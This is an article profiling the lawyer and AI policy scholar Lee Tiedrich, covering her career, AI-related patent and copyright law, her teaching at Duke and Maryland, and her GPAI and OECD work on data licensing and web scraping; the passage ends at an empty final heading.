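# Lee Tiedrich: from technology lawyer to AI policy scholar

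## Who is Lee Tiedrich, and what did she do as a technology lawyer?

Lee Tiedrich is an American electrical engineer and lawyer who works on the law and policy of artificial intelligence. She spent 28 years at Covington & Burling, a large law firm founded in Washington, where she negotiated technology contracts and helped run the firm's AI practice. Since 2021 she has taught at universities and advised public bodies.

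| Years | Post or qualification |
| --- | --- |
| 1988 | B.S.E. in electrical engineering, Duke University |
| 1991 | J.D. (law degree), University of Pennsylvania |
| about 1993 to 2021 | Covington & Burling, as associate and then partner |
| from 2021 | Duke University |
| from 2025 | University of Maryland, alongside Duke |

*Lee Tiedrich*, a biography published by Analysis Group, a consulting firm she advises, also lists her public roles. She was a consultant to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that issues AI principles and policy papers. She co-chaired expert work for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative that has now combined its work with the OECD's and has 44 member countries. She was senior AI adviser to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement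 methods and voluntary standards, including for AI. She was also a Senior Adviser to the 2025 and 2026 editions of the International AI Safety Report, a recurring scientific review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI.

### Engineer, then lawyer

Martindale's lawyer directory entry, *Ms. Lee Jamie Tiedrich*, and Duke University's page, *Lee J Tiedrich*, agree on the dates of her two degrees. She is also registered to practise before the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), which examines and grants patents. To register, even lawyers need a scientific or technical background and, with narrow exceptions, a pass in the office's own examination. Registered practitioners can draft and file patent applications for inventors, argue with the examiner over what the applications cover, and appeal to the office's board if the examiner refuses them. Lawyers don't need this registration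 to negotiate patent licences or sue over patents in court, and Tiedrich's work seems to have been mostly negotiation.

Her work immediately after law school is unclear. Martindale lists her admission to the Pennsylvania bar in 1991 and the District of Columbia bar in 1993, but no employer for the years between. Her biographies at Duke and Analysis Group don't cover that period, and neither does GPAI's *Lee Tiedrich*. She probably joined Covington in 1993, the year she was admitted to the District of Columbia bar, since she left in 2021 after 28 years there.

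### Twenty-eight years at Covington

She started as an associate, a salaried lawyer, and rose to partner. The only specific date for the promotion, 1999, comes from Marquis Who's *Lee J. Tiedrich Featured in The Wall Street Journal* (2026), a press release in which a biographical directory promotes one of its own entries. This is weak evidence, and the firm's own announcement of its new partners would be much better. The date is still plausible, because Analysis Group says she was a partner for more than two decades, which fits 1999 to 2021, and eight years from law school to partnership was not unusual at a large American firm.

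In a December 2021 interview, AI Magazine's *Lee Tiedrich*, she said she was the 22nd woman elected to the Covington partnership. The firm elected its first female partner in 1974, according to Covington's *Leaders in Diversity*. If Tiedrich was elected in 1999, Covington took 25 years to elect 22 women, fewer than one a year. She was also the founding chair of the firm's Women's Forum and co-chaired its Diversity Committee. Neither the interview nor the Marquis release gives dates for these posts or describes what the two bodies did under her.

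Tiedrich worked mainly on technology transactions, which are contracts to license, buy, sell or jointly develop technology and the rights in it. A National Law Review biography from her years at Covington lists patent licences, software and cloud agreements, media and trademark licences, hardware development agreements, settlements of intellectual property (IP) disputes, and deals for inventions that came out of universities or government-funded work. Unlike a patent licence, which covers something that already exists, a development agreement has to settle who will own something that nobody has made yet. Deals involving federally funded research also have to account for the US government, which generally keeps a licence to inventions it paid for. Tiedrich also handled the IP side of mergers, joint ventures and securities offerings, where a buyer or investor wants to know whether the company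 owns its technology.

*Lee Tiedrich*, a profile from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, adds data collaborations and AI governance, and lists digital health, autonomous vehicles and sports among her industries. Neither biography names a client or a deal. That is normal for a law firm, but it leaves outsiders little evidence of her legal work beyond her publications and her listing as a leading lawyer for patent licensing and transactions in the Legal 500, a directory that ranks lawyers.

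### The AI Initiative

Covington's AI Initiative brought together lawyers from the firm's existing practices. Tiedrich co-chaired it while remaining in the technology transactions and IP groups. A company building a diagnostic tool, for example, might need advice on patents, privacy, discrimination law and insurance at once, and the initiative was meant to provide it all together. Covington's *Artificial Intelligence Toolkit* lists services including AI and data governance, product counselling, compliance, corporate work and risk management. In the Compliance Podcast Network interview *Legal Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Lee Tiedrich*, she said the work also included advising clients on how to adapt their business to where policy was heading.

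The Initiative's start date is unclear. The firm was publishing a series of AI updates by July 2018, when National Law Review's *Covington Artificial Intelligence Update* (2018) covered a new Defense Department AI centre, but the updates don't show when the Initiative began. The firm's practice page, Covington's *Artificial Intelligence*, gives no year either. Without a start date, nobody can check Analysis Group's description of the Initiative as one of the first such efforts at an Am Law 50 firm (one of the fifty American law firms with the highest revenue).

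Biographies also differ on her role in the Initiative. According to GPAI and Duke University, she led it, but according to Analysis Group and the OECD's profile, *Lee Tiedrich*, she co-led it. "Co-chair" is the most reliable description, because her 2020 articles list her that way and she used the title in the 2021 interview. It is less certain who chaired the Initiative with her. The toolkit names Micaela McMurrough, Moritz Hüsch and Jennifer Johnson as well as Tiedrich, but does not identify anyone as chair.

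### A drug found with AI, under the law of 2020

On the podcast, Tiedrich broke AI down into algorithms and code, data, and hardware. The division matters to an IP lawyer because different rights protect each part. That summer, she and three Covington lawyers worked through the consequences in a trade journal article, *10 Best Practices for Artificial Intelligence-Related Intellectual Property* (Tiedrich, Discher and colleagues, 2020), for organisations that had to protect their AI work while governments were still deliberating. By then, the USPTO had published over 27,000 AI-related patent applications since 2017, more than 16,000 of them in the latest 18 months.

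The article mentions drug discovery only in passing, but an example from that field helps show how its advice fits together. Suppose a drug company rents an AI model from a software vendor, trains it further on its own laboratory results and a university hospital's data, and uses it to find molecules that might block a certain protein. The model returns two hundred candidates. A company chemist picks five and makes them, and one works.

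Whether the company can get a patent depends partly on the country. US law excludes abstract ideas, laws of nature and natural phenomena, including products of nature. Courts apply the two-step Alice/Mayo test, named after two Supreme Court cases. They ask whether the claim is directed to one of the exclusions and, if so, whether it adds something inventive. A newly synthesised molecule should pass, but the model's method of scoring molecules might not, since a court could treat it as abstract mathematics. In Europe, software of this kind may qualify if it serves a technical purpose. Tiedrich and colleagues therefore advised first choosing the countries in which to seek patents, then testing the invention against each country's rules.

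The application must also name the inventors, and by 2020 the British, European and American patent offices had all required them to be human. The article directs companies to the circumstances of "conception" and "reduction to practice". Conception means forming a definite and permanent idea of the complete, working invention, and in US law it decides who counts as an inventor. Reduction to practice means making the invention work, or filing an application that fully describes it. The chemist who chose and tested the molecule has some claim, and perhaps so does the data scientist who set up the search. The vendor's engineers have a weak claim, because they built a general tool and knew nothing about the protein. Nobody may qualify, because the model produced the full structure and the people only confirmed that it worked, a possibility the 2020 article does not address directly.

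In the United States, an invention initially belongs to its inventor unless an agreement provides otherwise. Tiedrich and colleagues recommended that a company secure the rights of every potential inventor, usually by contract. This is sensible because if the chemist, the data scientist and the vendor have all signed over their rights, the company owns the patent whichever of them the law treats as the inventor. But a contract can only transfer rights that somebody has, so it cannot give the company a patent on a molecule that no human conceived.

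A patent also has a drawback, because the inventors must make the invention public. The application has to show that they possessed the invention and describe it well enough for a skilled reader to make and use it. If the invention improves on an AI system that few people know, the description may have to be quite detailed.

Tiedrich and colleagues preferred a trade secret where the invention may fail the patent tests, where a patent costs more than it is worth, or where the company needs protection for longer than a patent lasts. In the example, the molecule would make a poor secret because a competitor can buy the pill and analyse it. The retrained model and the list of failed candidates are better suited, since neither has to leave the company. Secrecy requires access controls, non-disclosure agreements, training and audits, and in 2020 the pandemic also made rules for people working from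 home necessary.

Contracts are the last of the ten practices, but they matter a lot in this example. US copyright protects how someone selects or arranges facts, not the facts themselves, so the laboratory results have little protection of their own once another party holds them. European law also gives a limited right to those who invest significantly in compiling a database. The company and the vendor need to agree who owns the retrained model and its outputs, and whether the vendor may reuse the company's data for other customers. The hospital will want limits on the use of its data and may want a share of the proceeds.

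If the company has the model write a leaflet for patients, it is similarly unclear who owns the copyright. The US Copyright Office would register only works that humans created. Some American case law suggested that a program's author also owns its output if the program did the "lion's share" of the work, so the vendor could own the leaflet. British law instead treated the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. Here too, the advice was to obtain the rights of every possible author by contract.

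### Inventors and authors since 2020

The courts have since confirmed the rule that inventors must be human. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patents, rejected the computer scientist Stephen Thaler's attempt to have an AI system named as inventor. It did not decide whether inventions people make with AI's help can be patented.

In February 2024 the USPTO told examiners to apply the Pannu factors, a court test of whether each joint inventor contributed enough, to people working with AI. In November 2025 it withdrew that guidance entirely. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies one standard to all inventions, whether or not AI was involved. Digital Policy Alert's *Patent and Trademark Office released Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* explains that the Pannu factors now matter only where several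 people may be joint inventors, because an AI system is not a person and cannot be a co-inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) played down the change. They argued that both versions rest on the same court decisions, and that the difference is that the administration wants examiners to be more willing to grant patents.

So the drug company may find it easier to satisfy the patent office than in 2024, but it could still lose the patent in court. The law firm Nixon Peabody warned in an alert, which the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 summarised in *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), that the guidance does not bind judges, who have yet to rule on its approach. Defendants in patent suits may well argue that no human conceived the invention. Going by another recent case, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent, including claims that people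 did contribute to.

The alert recommends having at least one human inventor for every claim and recording what each person did, including the prompts they wrote. Asking a model to find genes that meet stated criteria in data from patients with a particular cancer is good evidence of human conception. If the company only asked the model to find possible therapies in all cancer data, it would have to point to creative selection or testing afterwards instead. By that reasoning, the chemist who picked five molecules out of two hundred could matter a great deal. The 2020 article includes the fallback to trade secrets but doesn't mention keeping prompts.

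Thaler lost on copyright too. He had named his "Creativity Machine" as the author of a picture, the Copyright Office refused to register it, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2025. On March 2, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Bomboy (2026) recounts in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*. The law firm Knobbe Martens, in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, treats that as essentially extending the rule nationwide. This seems too strong, since declining to hear a case doesn't decide its merits. The firm is right that the amount of human involvement a work needs remains unresolved. For the patients' leaflet, the vendor and user now have to ask whether anyone owns the text before asking which of them does.

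### Data, licences and early policy writing

Two of the ten practices anticipate her later OECD and GPAI work on data scraping and standard contract terms. One concerns text and data mining, the automated analysis of large bodies of text or data, which the drug company might use to train its model on published chemistry papers. Tiedrich and colleagues explained that a 2019 EU directive required member states to exempt such mining from copyright infringement unless the rights holder had prohibited it. This is the directive's general exception; a separate one for research organisations has no such opt-out. In the United States, Tiedrich and colleagues found only a patchwork of fair use, trademark and contract law, the federal computer-fraud statute and state law.

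The other recommended practice was to consider ready-made licences, both for material a company takes from others and for material it shares. Open source licences usually cover software, and Creative Commons licences cover other copyrighted works and databases. The advice was also to read the terms, because "free" licences vary.

Tiedrich was writing about AI policy in the same months. In April 2020, *Recent Developments in Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy* (Tiedrich, Altvater and Yoon, 2020) described a bipartisan House bill to coordinate federal AI work. The bill included $391 million over five years for NIST to develop voluntary standards, a risk framework and guidance on data sharing. The paper compared this light-touch approach with stricter proposals in California and the European Union without favoring either. Congress enacted a version of the bill in January 2021.

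Four days after that essay, Tiedrich and Qadir (2020) published a guide for companies, *10 Steps To Creating Trustworthy AI Applications*. They started from the OECD's 2019 principles and turned them into routine steps, such as assessing the risk of each application, setting up a committee of lawyers, engineers and business staff, documenting decisions, and testing before and after release. They advised judging risk by use as well as by sector, citing the European Commission's example that health care is a high-risk field but software that schedules hospital appointments usually poses no significant risk.

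## What has she done at Duke and the University of Maryland?

Tiedrich moved from Covington to Duke in late 2021, and that December AI Magazine asked her why, after 28 years. She said she had studied electrical engineering at Duke and admired its teaching across disciplines, and that the university had started a Science and Technology Initiative to work on hard problems through collaboration. After decades of leading mixed teams on technology matters, she wanted to help prepare students for that kind of work. She didn't say why she was leaving legal practice, and Duke reposted the interview on its site, so it is best read as an announcement.

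She had already taught at two law schools, as a Senior Lecturing Fellow at Duke and as an adjunct at the University of Pennsylvania. A speaker biography from Arizona State University's law school, written around the time of the move, describes the Penn post as still current, but neither account gives dates or names a course. She also sat on the Board of Visitors of Duke's engineering school. According to APCO Worldwide, a consultancy she now advises, she chaired the board's strategy committee before she joined the faculty.

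At Duke she planned a new practicum with outside clients and a new law school seminar. She also intended to keep writing, brief policymakers and moderate panels, such as one on the EU's AI Act at a roundtable in Athens. As an alumna of the engineering school, she hoped to strengthen its links with other parts of the university.

### Her posts and what the titles mean

| Post | Where | Dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
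| Distinguished Faculty Fellow in Ethical Technology | Duke Initiative for Science & Society | 2022 to 2023 |
| Visiting Professor of the Practice of Law | Duke Law School | 2022 to 2023 |
| Distinguished Faculty Fellow in Law and Responsible Technology | Duke Initiative for Science & Society | from 2023 |
| Executive in Residence | Duke's Pratt School of Engineering | from 2023 |
| Adjunct Professor | Duke's graduate and professional engineering programmes | later, start date unclear |
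| AIM Fellow | University of Maryland's AI institute | 2025, for one year |
| Visiting Professor of the Practice | University of Maryland's College of Information | from 2025 |
| Co-director | University of Maryland's Tech Policy Hub | from 2025 |

The Duke dates come from the university's list of her appointments. The first date is slightly off, since she was already using the Ethical Technology title in the December 2021 interview. The law school post began on January 1, 2022. APCO's biography also lists the title "Responsible Technology Scholar in AI", which is not on Duke's list.

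All of these posts are outside the tenure system. Tenured professors, who normally gain that status after several years of probation and a review of their research, can be dismissed only for serious cause or in a financial emergency. Universities appoint professors of the practice for their professional experience, usually on fixed-term contracts. "Visiting" means that the appointment is temporary. Adjuncts usually teach part time, often for a fee per course, and many have their main job elsewhere. "Fellow" and "executive in residence" have no standard meaning and vary by programme. Terms also vary between universities, but her titles are good evidence that Duke and Maryland wanted a practitioner in their classrooms. They are much weaker evidence about her research, for which her publications are a better guide.

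It is harder to tell which Duke posts she still holds. Duke's engineering school lists only the adjunct professorship, so the fellowship and the executive post have probably ended. APCO describes her Duke appointments as past and omits the adjunct title. Analysis Group calls her a faculty member at Duke and Maryland in the heading of its biography but uses the past tense in the text. "Adjunct professor" is the best description of her current position at Duke, though an adjunct can keep the title without teaching much.

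### The practicum and the law seminar

The Ethical Tech Practicum began in spring 2022 as a three-credit law course. Duke Law School's *476.01 Ethical Technology Practicum* describes technology as having moved well ahead of law and policy, so organisations were developing their own practices, often through teams drawn from several departments. These teams rely on existing and proposed laws and on "soft law", meaning principles and standards that are not legally binding. They may also give developers ethical guidance during product design, an approach known as "ethics by design".

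After learning these frameworks, students worked in teams to help an organisation plan how to manage the ethical development of one technology in its portfolio. Tiedrich wanted each team to include students from different Duke schools, and the clients to be corporations and non-profits. There was no final exam, and the grade depended on the steps students took in developing the plan, their work with the client, the finished plan and a presentation.

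Suppose, for example, that a hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions about their bills. A law student looks up what privacy and consumer protection law require, an engineering student tests how often the chatbot gets a bill wrong, and a bioethics student asks what happens to patients who don't realise they are talking to a machine. If the tests go badly, the engineering student may want six more months while the hospital wants to launch in two. The team still has to give the hospital one plan, including who can switch the chatbot off.

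This is close to what Tiedrich and Qadir had advised companies to do in 2020, when they recommended a committee of lawyers, engineers and business staff. In the practicum, the students took the committee's role. Duke's course descriptions don't name a client or include a finished plan, so there is no public evidence of whether an organisation followed the students' advice.

The practicum later ran under a bioethics course number. Duke University's *BIOETHIC 676* lists it for spring 2023, fall 2023 and fall 2024, with Tiedrich and Thomas Skerik Sowers as recent instructors. Tiedrich's Duke profile lists the fall 2023 course and a spring 2025 independent study course, in which students do their own research under supervision. The profile doesn't list the practicum for fall 2024, so Sowers probably taught it that term.

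Her AI Law and Policy seminar at the law school was much broader. She told AI Magazine that students would work on how society should design a legal and policy framework that captures AI's economic and social benefits while reducing its risks. That question covers most of AI policy, and she didn't explain in the interview how she meant to divide it up. Nita Farahany taught a course with the same name, Duke Law School's *364.01 AI Law and Policy*, in fall 2024, after Tiedrich's visiting post in law had ended.

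### Research at Duke

*Ethical Technology*, a Duke University brochure from around 2022, describes the programme that Tiedrich had joined. The programme offered courses, a speaker series and paid research assistantships in which students helped faculty prepare policy proposals for international committees. Its research covered data commons, which are shared pools of data with common rules for access and use. This work aimed to develop a framework for building ethics and legal compliance into a commons from its formation onwards.

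Another project at Duke was about whether data needed new standard agreements, similar to open source and Creative Commons licences. Tiedrich had already recommended ready-made licences to companies in 2020. Standard agreements for data became a large part of her work for GPAI. Duke lists her as principal investigator, the person responsible for a funded project, on two GPAI awards: a research award in 2022 and a public service award for 2023 to 2024. Duke also hosted a GPAI workshop.

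The brochure also announced that Tiedrich would co-author a casebook on AI law, a textbook of court decisions and commentary for law students. The casebook may never have been published, since APCO's recent biography of her doesn't mention it, even though it lists a single chapter in a forthcoming book.

### Maryland from 2025

Maryland brought her in with a grant from its Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM). The university launched AIM in spring 2024 and, with its partners, planned to invest more than $100 million in it over ten years. *AIM Seed Grants Support 22 AI Research Projects* (Robinson, 2025) lists the institute's first round of awards, which totalled about $1.5 million. Most went to research projects. Under the fellowship programme, Katie Shilton of the College of Information and Charles Harry of the School of Public Policy proposed to host Tiedrich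 for a one-year residency, in a project called "Establishing an AI Technology Policy Hub of International Standing at UMD".

In June 2025 the University of Maryland's Tech Policy Hub announced that Tiedrich would join as co-leader. Ido Sivan-Sevilla had founded the Hub, and its researchers were already publishing on subjects such as web privacy and the exposure of US county governments to cyberattack. The Hub brings together researchers, officials, companies and campaigners from the Washington area, and studies how technology issues get onto the political agenda and how to tell whether a policy works. It is easy to see why an academic group near Washington would want a co-leader with her contacts. It is less clear how much she changed the Hub, because the announcements describe her planned work and not its results.

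She also became a visiting professor of the practice at the University of Maryland's College of Information, according to the university's *New International AI Safety Update Warns of Rapidly Evolving Risks* (2025). In fall 2025 she taught a graduate course there with the computer scientist Gabriel Kaptchuk, who had taught an earlier version at the university with Sivan-Sevilla in 2024.

The University of Maryland course *Governing Algorithms and Algorithmic Governance* addressed a question much like the one in her Duke seminar, how to get the most benefit from AI systems with the least risk, but it covered technical mechanisms as well as social ones. The first unit dealt with the stakes and the policy proposals then emerging, the second with familiar problems and the best technical answers to them, and the third with newer problems. The class met once a week for nearly three hours, with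 guest lectures, discussion and exercises. Doctoral students in computer science could count it towards their requirements in AI.

According to the University of Maryland's *Governing Algorithms & Algorithmic Governance* (2025), students had to connect the policy and computational meanings of ideas such as fairness, privacy and accountability, and to work through difficult trade-offs until they reached consensus. Having two teachers might help with an idea like fairness. A lawyer may ask whether a hiring tool puts one racial group at a disadvantage. A computer scientist has to turn that question into a measurement, such as the share of qualified applicants in each group that the tool rejects. There are several reasonable measurements, and a tool can do well on one and badly on another, so somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than mathematics.

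One session covered NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that organises the work of handling AI risks under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Tiedrich had advised NIST, and the guest speaker was its former chief of AI. Students worked in groups on a realistic hypothetical case and presented their answers for critique, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD INFO College's Lee Tiedrich Leads Global Efforts to Shape AI Policy*. The exercise was smaller than the Duke practicum, where students worked for a real client throughout the course, but here the students could question someone with inside knowledge of the framework. Tiedrich called them "really creative", though a teacher's praise in a university news story is little evidence of how much they learned.

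The fellowship was for one year, so it has probably ended. The University of Maryland invited applications for another round, then announced in *AIM Fellows* that the programme could not go ahead in 2026–27, without giving a reason. The university's staff directory still lists all three of her roles, but it also calls her a current NIST adviser, which is out of date. The algorithmic governance course is listed again for fall 2026, with no instructor named. She may well still be a visiting professor and co-director of the Hub, but the public record doesn't confirm it.

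### Advising companies

Tiedrich is also the founder and chief executive of Tiedrich Global Strategies, an advisory firm. APCO, a public affairs consultancy, calls the firm recent in a biography of her that also mentions the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, so she probably set it up in late 2025 or 2026. She sits on APCO's International Advisory Council and is a Strategic Advisor at Analysis Group, which often supplies expert economic analysis in lawsuits.

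Analysis Group's biography has the fullest description of her consulting work. She helps companies, boards and investors make money from AI and data while managing legal, regulatory and geopolitical risk. This includes protecting IP, setting up AI governance, following regulation in different countries and advising on mergers. She also supports parties in complex disputes. Much of this resembles her work at Covington, though the biography doesn't say whether she now gives legal advice or only strategic advice. It lists no clients.

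So Tiedrich advises companies on the rules she also studies. For instance, a company that wants to train a model on scraped data could hire her to advise on a subject she has written about for the OECD. Outside consulting is common among law and business faculty, and much of what practitioners bring to a university is knowledge of how companies make decisions. Knowing about her consulting is still useful to readers of her policy work, because her clients may have a financial interest in the rules she writes about.

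An older copy of Tiedrich's Duke University profile, from her time as Executive in Residence and probably before she founded her firm, has a section headed "External Relationships". Duke asks people to disclose outside interests, including those of their immediate families, and puts a plan in place to manage any conflicts where appropriate. Its standard notice for this section says that the faculty member or a close relative has reported outside activities with the organisations listed. The heading therefore suggests that Duke had received a disclosure, but it doesn't identify the organisations or mean that Duke found a conflict. The OECD's profile of Tiedrich lists her current roles with Tiedrich Global Strategies, APCO and Analysis Group on the same page as her articles.

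## What did she work on as an OECD and GPAI expert?

Much of Tiedrich's policy writing since 2022 has been about how AI developers can lawfully get the data they need. She did most of it for GPAI and the OECD, which were separate bodies when she started.

GPAI began in 2020 with fifteen founding members. Member governments set its direction, and experts from universities, companies and civil society did the research in working groups, on subjects such as data governance and responsible AI. Centres in Montreal and Paris supported the projects. The OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat but had its own AI programme and expert groups. In July 2024 the two organisations announced that they would combine this work, which the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability* page now presents under the GPAI name.

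A government delegate speaks for a country and helps decide what the organisation approves. An expert speaks only for herself, and a consultant does agreed work for a fee. Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim's *Preliminary Report on Data and AI Model Licensing* (2022) lists Tiedrich as an expert and her two research assistants as contractors of Inria, the French research institute behind the Paris centre. According to the report, its contents are the contributors' personal opinions, not the views of GPAI or its member governments. In practice the roles overlapped. Tiedrich also held her GPAI awards at Duke, and the OECD's profile lists her as both a consultant and an expert.

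By November 2022 she belonged to GPAI's innovation and commercialisation group, co-chaired its IP committee and co-led a committee on AI and climate. According to her GPAI biography, she later joined the board of CEIMIA, the Montreal centre. Her OECD profile also lists her membership of expert groups on AI compute and on AI, data and privacy, but gives no dates. She had probably joined the compute group by November 2022, when she co-wrote an OECD article on AI computing. The privacy group came later, since she described it as new in March 2024.

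### Why data needs its own licences

The 2022 report examined whether the ready-made licences that Tiedrich had recommended to companies in 2020 could work for the data and models behind AI. Her co-lead was Josef Drexl, a director of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in Munich. The committee interviewed people from eight organisations, including Google, Microsoft, Creative Commons and the Linux Foundation.

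Open source and Creative Commons licences work because copyright protects software, writing and pictures. Anyone who copies the work needs permission, which the licence grants on certain conditions. But copyright may not cover a table of measurements. Creative Commons wrote in 2021 that it was unclear whether copyright, and therefore its licences, applied to AI training.

The price is also hard to agree on, because neither side knows what the data is worth until somebody has analysed it. In a European Commission survey of 979 small and medium-sized companies, about a third had tried to get data from another company, and 39% of those, or roughly one in eight of all the companies surveyed, had difficulties. The most common reason companies gave for not getting data from others, at 52%, was that they didn't use data in their business or produced their own, so better contracts wouldn't change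 much for those companies.

The evidence on liability is mixed too. Most of the committee's interviewees said deciding who bears the legal risk gets in the way of deals. But in a 2017 Commission consultation, only 5% of respondents gave fear of liability as a reason for not using other companies' data. Most of the interviewees were lawyers, who may be quicker to see legal obstacles than the businesses they advise. Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim warned against generalising from the interviews, though they thought new AI regulation could be making companies more worried about liability.

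### What standard terms would settle

Suppose a hospital wants to let a start-up train a model on 50,000 chest scans and the accompanying doctors' notes. The topics for standard terms listed in the 2022 report cover most of what their lawyers would have to negotiate. The clauses below are invented examples of what a standard form might offer.

| Question | Possible standard term |
| --- | --- |
| What may the start-up do with the scans? | Train and test one diagnostic model |
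| Who owns the trained model? | The start-up, with free use for the hospital |
| How do they protect patients? | The hospital removes identifying details, and the start-up promises not to try to identify anyone |
| What if some scans have the wrong labels? | The hospital guarantees a stated error rate, or offers the data "as is" at a lower price |
| Who pays if a patient sues? | Whichever side broke its promises, up to a limit |
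| What happens at the end? | The start-up deletes the scans but keeps the model |

The contract also needs a default for anything it doesn't mention, such as training a second model. Such uses are forbidden if the parties treat the deal as a licence and allowed if they treat it as a sale.

Without standard terms, a start-up that needs scans from ten hospitals negotiates all this ten times. It could end up with ten definitions of "identifying details" and have to follow the strictest. If everyone starts from the same clauses, each hospital picks an option for each question, and the lawyers can spend their time on the price and anything unusual. This helps most when a small hospital can't afford a specialist. But standard terms can't make the sharing lawful if privacy law forbids it.

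Tiedrich, Drexl and Kim recommended a menu of terms for parties to choose from, because they thought a complete agreement that worked internationally was hardly feasible in the short term. They also expected some parties to keep writing their own contracts.

### From the workshops to the 2025 study

The committee next held two workshops, one at Drexl's institute in Munich and one that Duke hosted in Washington. The workshops led to a 2023 report, *Fostering Contractual Pathways for Responsible AI Data and Model Sharing*, which the Max Planck Institute credits to Drexl, Alban Avdulla, Kim and Tiedrich. The committee wanted to give others a platform for developing terms and didn't produce a finished licence. In an article about the project, *How can standard contract terms advance responsible AI data and model sharing*, Tiedrich and Avdulla argued that access to suitable data could reduce bias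 and hallucination in AI and help competition.

Tiedrich then worked with the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, on a study based on 15 interviews and an online survey across eight jurisdictions. In January 2025 she and three co-authors summarised it in *How might standard contract terms help unlock responsible AI data sharing?*. They give the example of "non-commercial", a phrase that many data licences use without defining. A university may not know whether it can use data under such a licence in a project funded by a drug company, so it doesn't use the data. Attribution rules also cause problems, because a model can learn from a data set without reproducing any of it.

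The proposed answer was a set of standard licences, or a fixed core with optional clauses for particular laws or uses. Some practitioners didn't want licences to refer to ethical codes, because a code can change after the parties sign.

Two GPAI reports and a further study ended by recommending that somebody bring the interested parties together to write the licences. MLCommons, an industry consortium, reports that no standard data licence has been widely adopted. The main difficulty seems to be writing one that both sides want. The Linux Foundation and Microsoft already had templates in 2022, but one of Microsoft's required the developer to release the trained model as open source, which many companies would refuse to do.

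There is still a good case for trying. *Rethinking AI data* (2026), an article on a later GPAI-associated project, points out that organisations' private databases hold even more data than the public web. Scrapers can't reach most of it, so developers need agreements to use it.

### The OECD paper on scraped data

Developers often scrape data from the open web without asking permission. In 2022, the IP committee published *Guidelines for Scraping or Collecting Publicly Accessible Data* alongside its licensing report, and noted that no international copyright exception covers scraping. Tiedrich returned to the subject in March 2024 with an article for the OECD, *The AI data scraping challenge*. She cited benefits of scraping, including its use in research on opioid deaths and its potential to make AI work in neglected languages. But she also wrote that some developers profit from other people's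 work without consent or payment, and that many of those people can't afford to sue. She recommended a combination of laws, codes of conduct, standard contract terms, technical tools and education.

The OECD published *Intellectual property issues in artificial intelligence trained on scraped data* in February 2025. Its working party on AI had discussed the subject in November 2023 and again in June 2024, just before the merger with GPAI. The paper's working definition of scraping is the automated extraction of information from third-party websites, databases or social media platforms. Norton Rose Fulbright's *OECD AI paper IP issues in AI trained on scraped data* describes scraping as typically automatic, large in scale and done without coordinating with the site.

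A second definition, which the law firm Abreu Advogados quotes in *OECD Report on Artificial Intelligence, Data Scraping and the Challenges* (2025), covers only the extraction of AI training data. The difference could matter in a code of conduct. For example, a travel site that copies airlines' prices every hour is scraping under the broad definition, but under the narrow one only if it trains a model on those prices. Both definitions differ from that of data mining.

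The paper sorts the people and organisations affected into five groups. A newspaper article can pass through the hands of all of them:

- Creators and other rights holders, here the journalist and the newspaper, may find it hard to protect the article.
- Technology companies and platforms may host a copy that others scrape, and may scrape other sites themselves.
- Data aggregators collect the article with billions of other pages and pass the collection on, free or for a fee.
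- AI developers train models on the collection.
- Research institutions may use the same collection to study, say, how newspapers cover drug deaths.

A single rule would affect these groups very differently. For example, a ban on scraping without consent would help the newspaper but could stop the academic study.

The OECD's summary, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, sets out the paper's four proposals. One is a voluntary code of conduct with general rules for everyone and specific ones for aggregators and users of scraped data. It could include common definitions, documentation requirements and a registry for monitoring who follows it. Another is a set of standard contract terms that parties could choose to use as a starting point for negotiation. A third is awareness campaigns, so that creators know their rights and users know which prompts are likely to produce infringing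 copies.

The remaining proposal is for standard technical tools to control access, monitor contracts automatically and pay rights holders directly. Many sites rely on robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone. Norton Rose Fulbright explains that a scraper can ignore the file, and that many sites haven't set it up to match their own terms of service. A newspaper's terms might forbid all scraping while its robots.txt file allows it. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) found related problems in scraped collections of images and text, including inconsistent consent and poor data governance. Better tools would at least make it harder for a scraper's operator to claim not to have known that the owner objected.

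### Would a voluntary code work?

The law firm Sheppard Mullin objects in *OECD Report On Data Scraping And AI* (2025) that voluntary commitments work only if everyone adopts them, and that bad actors are unlikely to comply. A company that signs may also have to pay for data that its competitors take for free.

Many rights holders want more than a code. In the Statement on AI Training, thousands of creators say that nobody should be allowed to train generative AI on creative works without a licence. The OECD paper cites the statement in support of standard terms, but optional terms would give the signatories much less than they asked for. Tiedrich had reported in 2024 that a British working group on copyright and AI had failed to agree on a voluntary code.

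Some developers, by contrast, think the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes too far. The code is voluntary, though it is backed by legal duties in the AI Act. According to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), signatories promise not to bypass technical barriers to scraping and to avoid listed piracy sites. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went beyond the Act.

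The OECD paper replies that voluntary tools can help now, while laws still differ between countries, and that policymakers can consider them together with changes to the law. This is a fair answer to anyone who fears that a code would replace legislation, but a weaker one to Sheppard Mullin, because it gives scrapers that benefit from the present situation little reason to join. Technical barriers would stop some of these companies and a public registry might embarrass others, but the rest would probably need the threat of a lawsuit.

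Recent deals suggest the threat works. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) observes that some major rights holders couldn't or wouldn't reach voluntary agreements and went to court. Warner Music sued the AI music companies Udio and Suno, then settled with both in November 2025. The Suno settlement provided for licensed AI music. In December, the New York Times sued the AI search company Perplexity, alleging that it kept scraping articles after repeated demands to stop.

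### Where the courts stand

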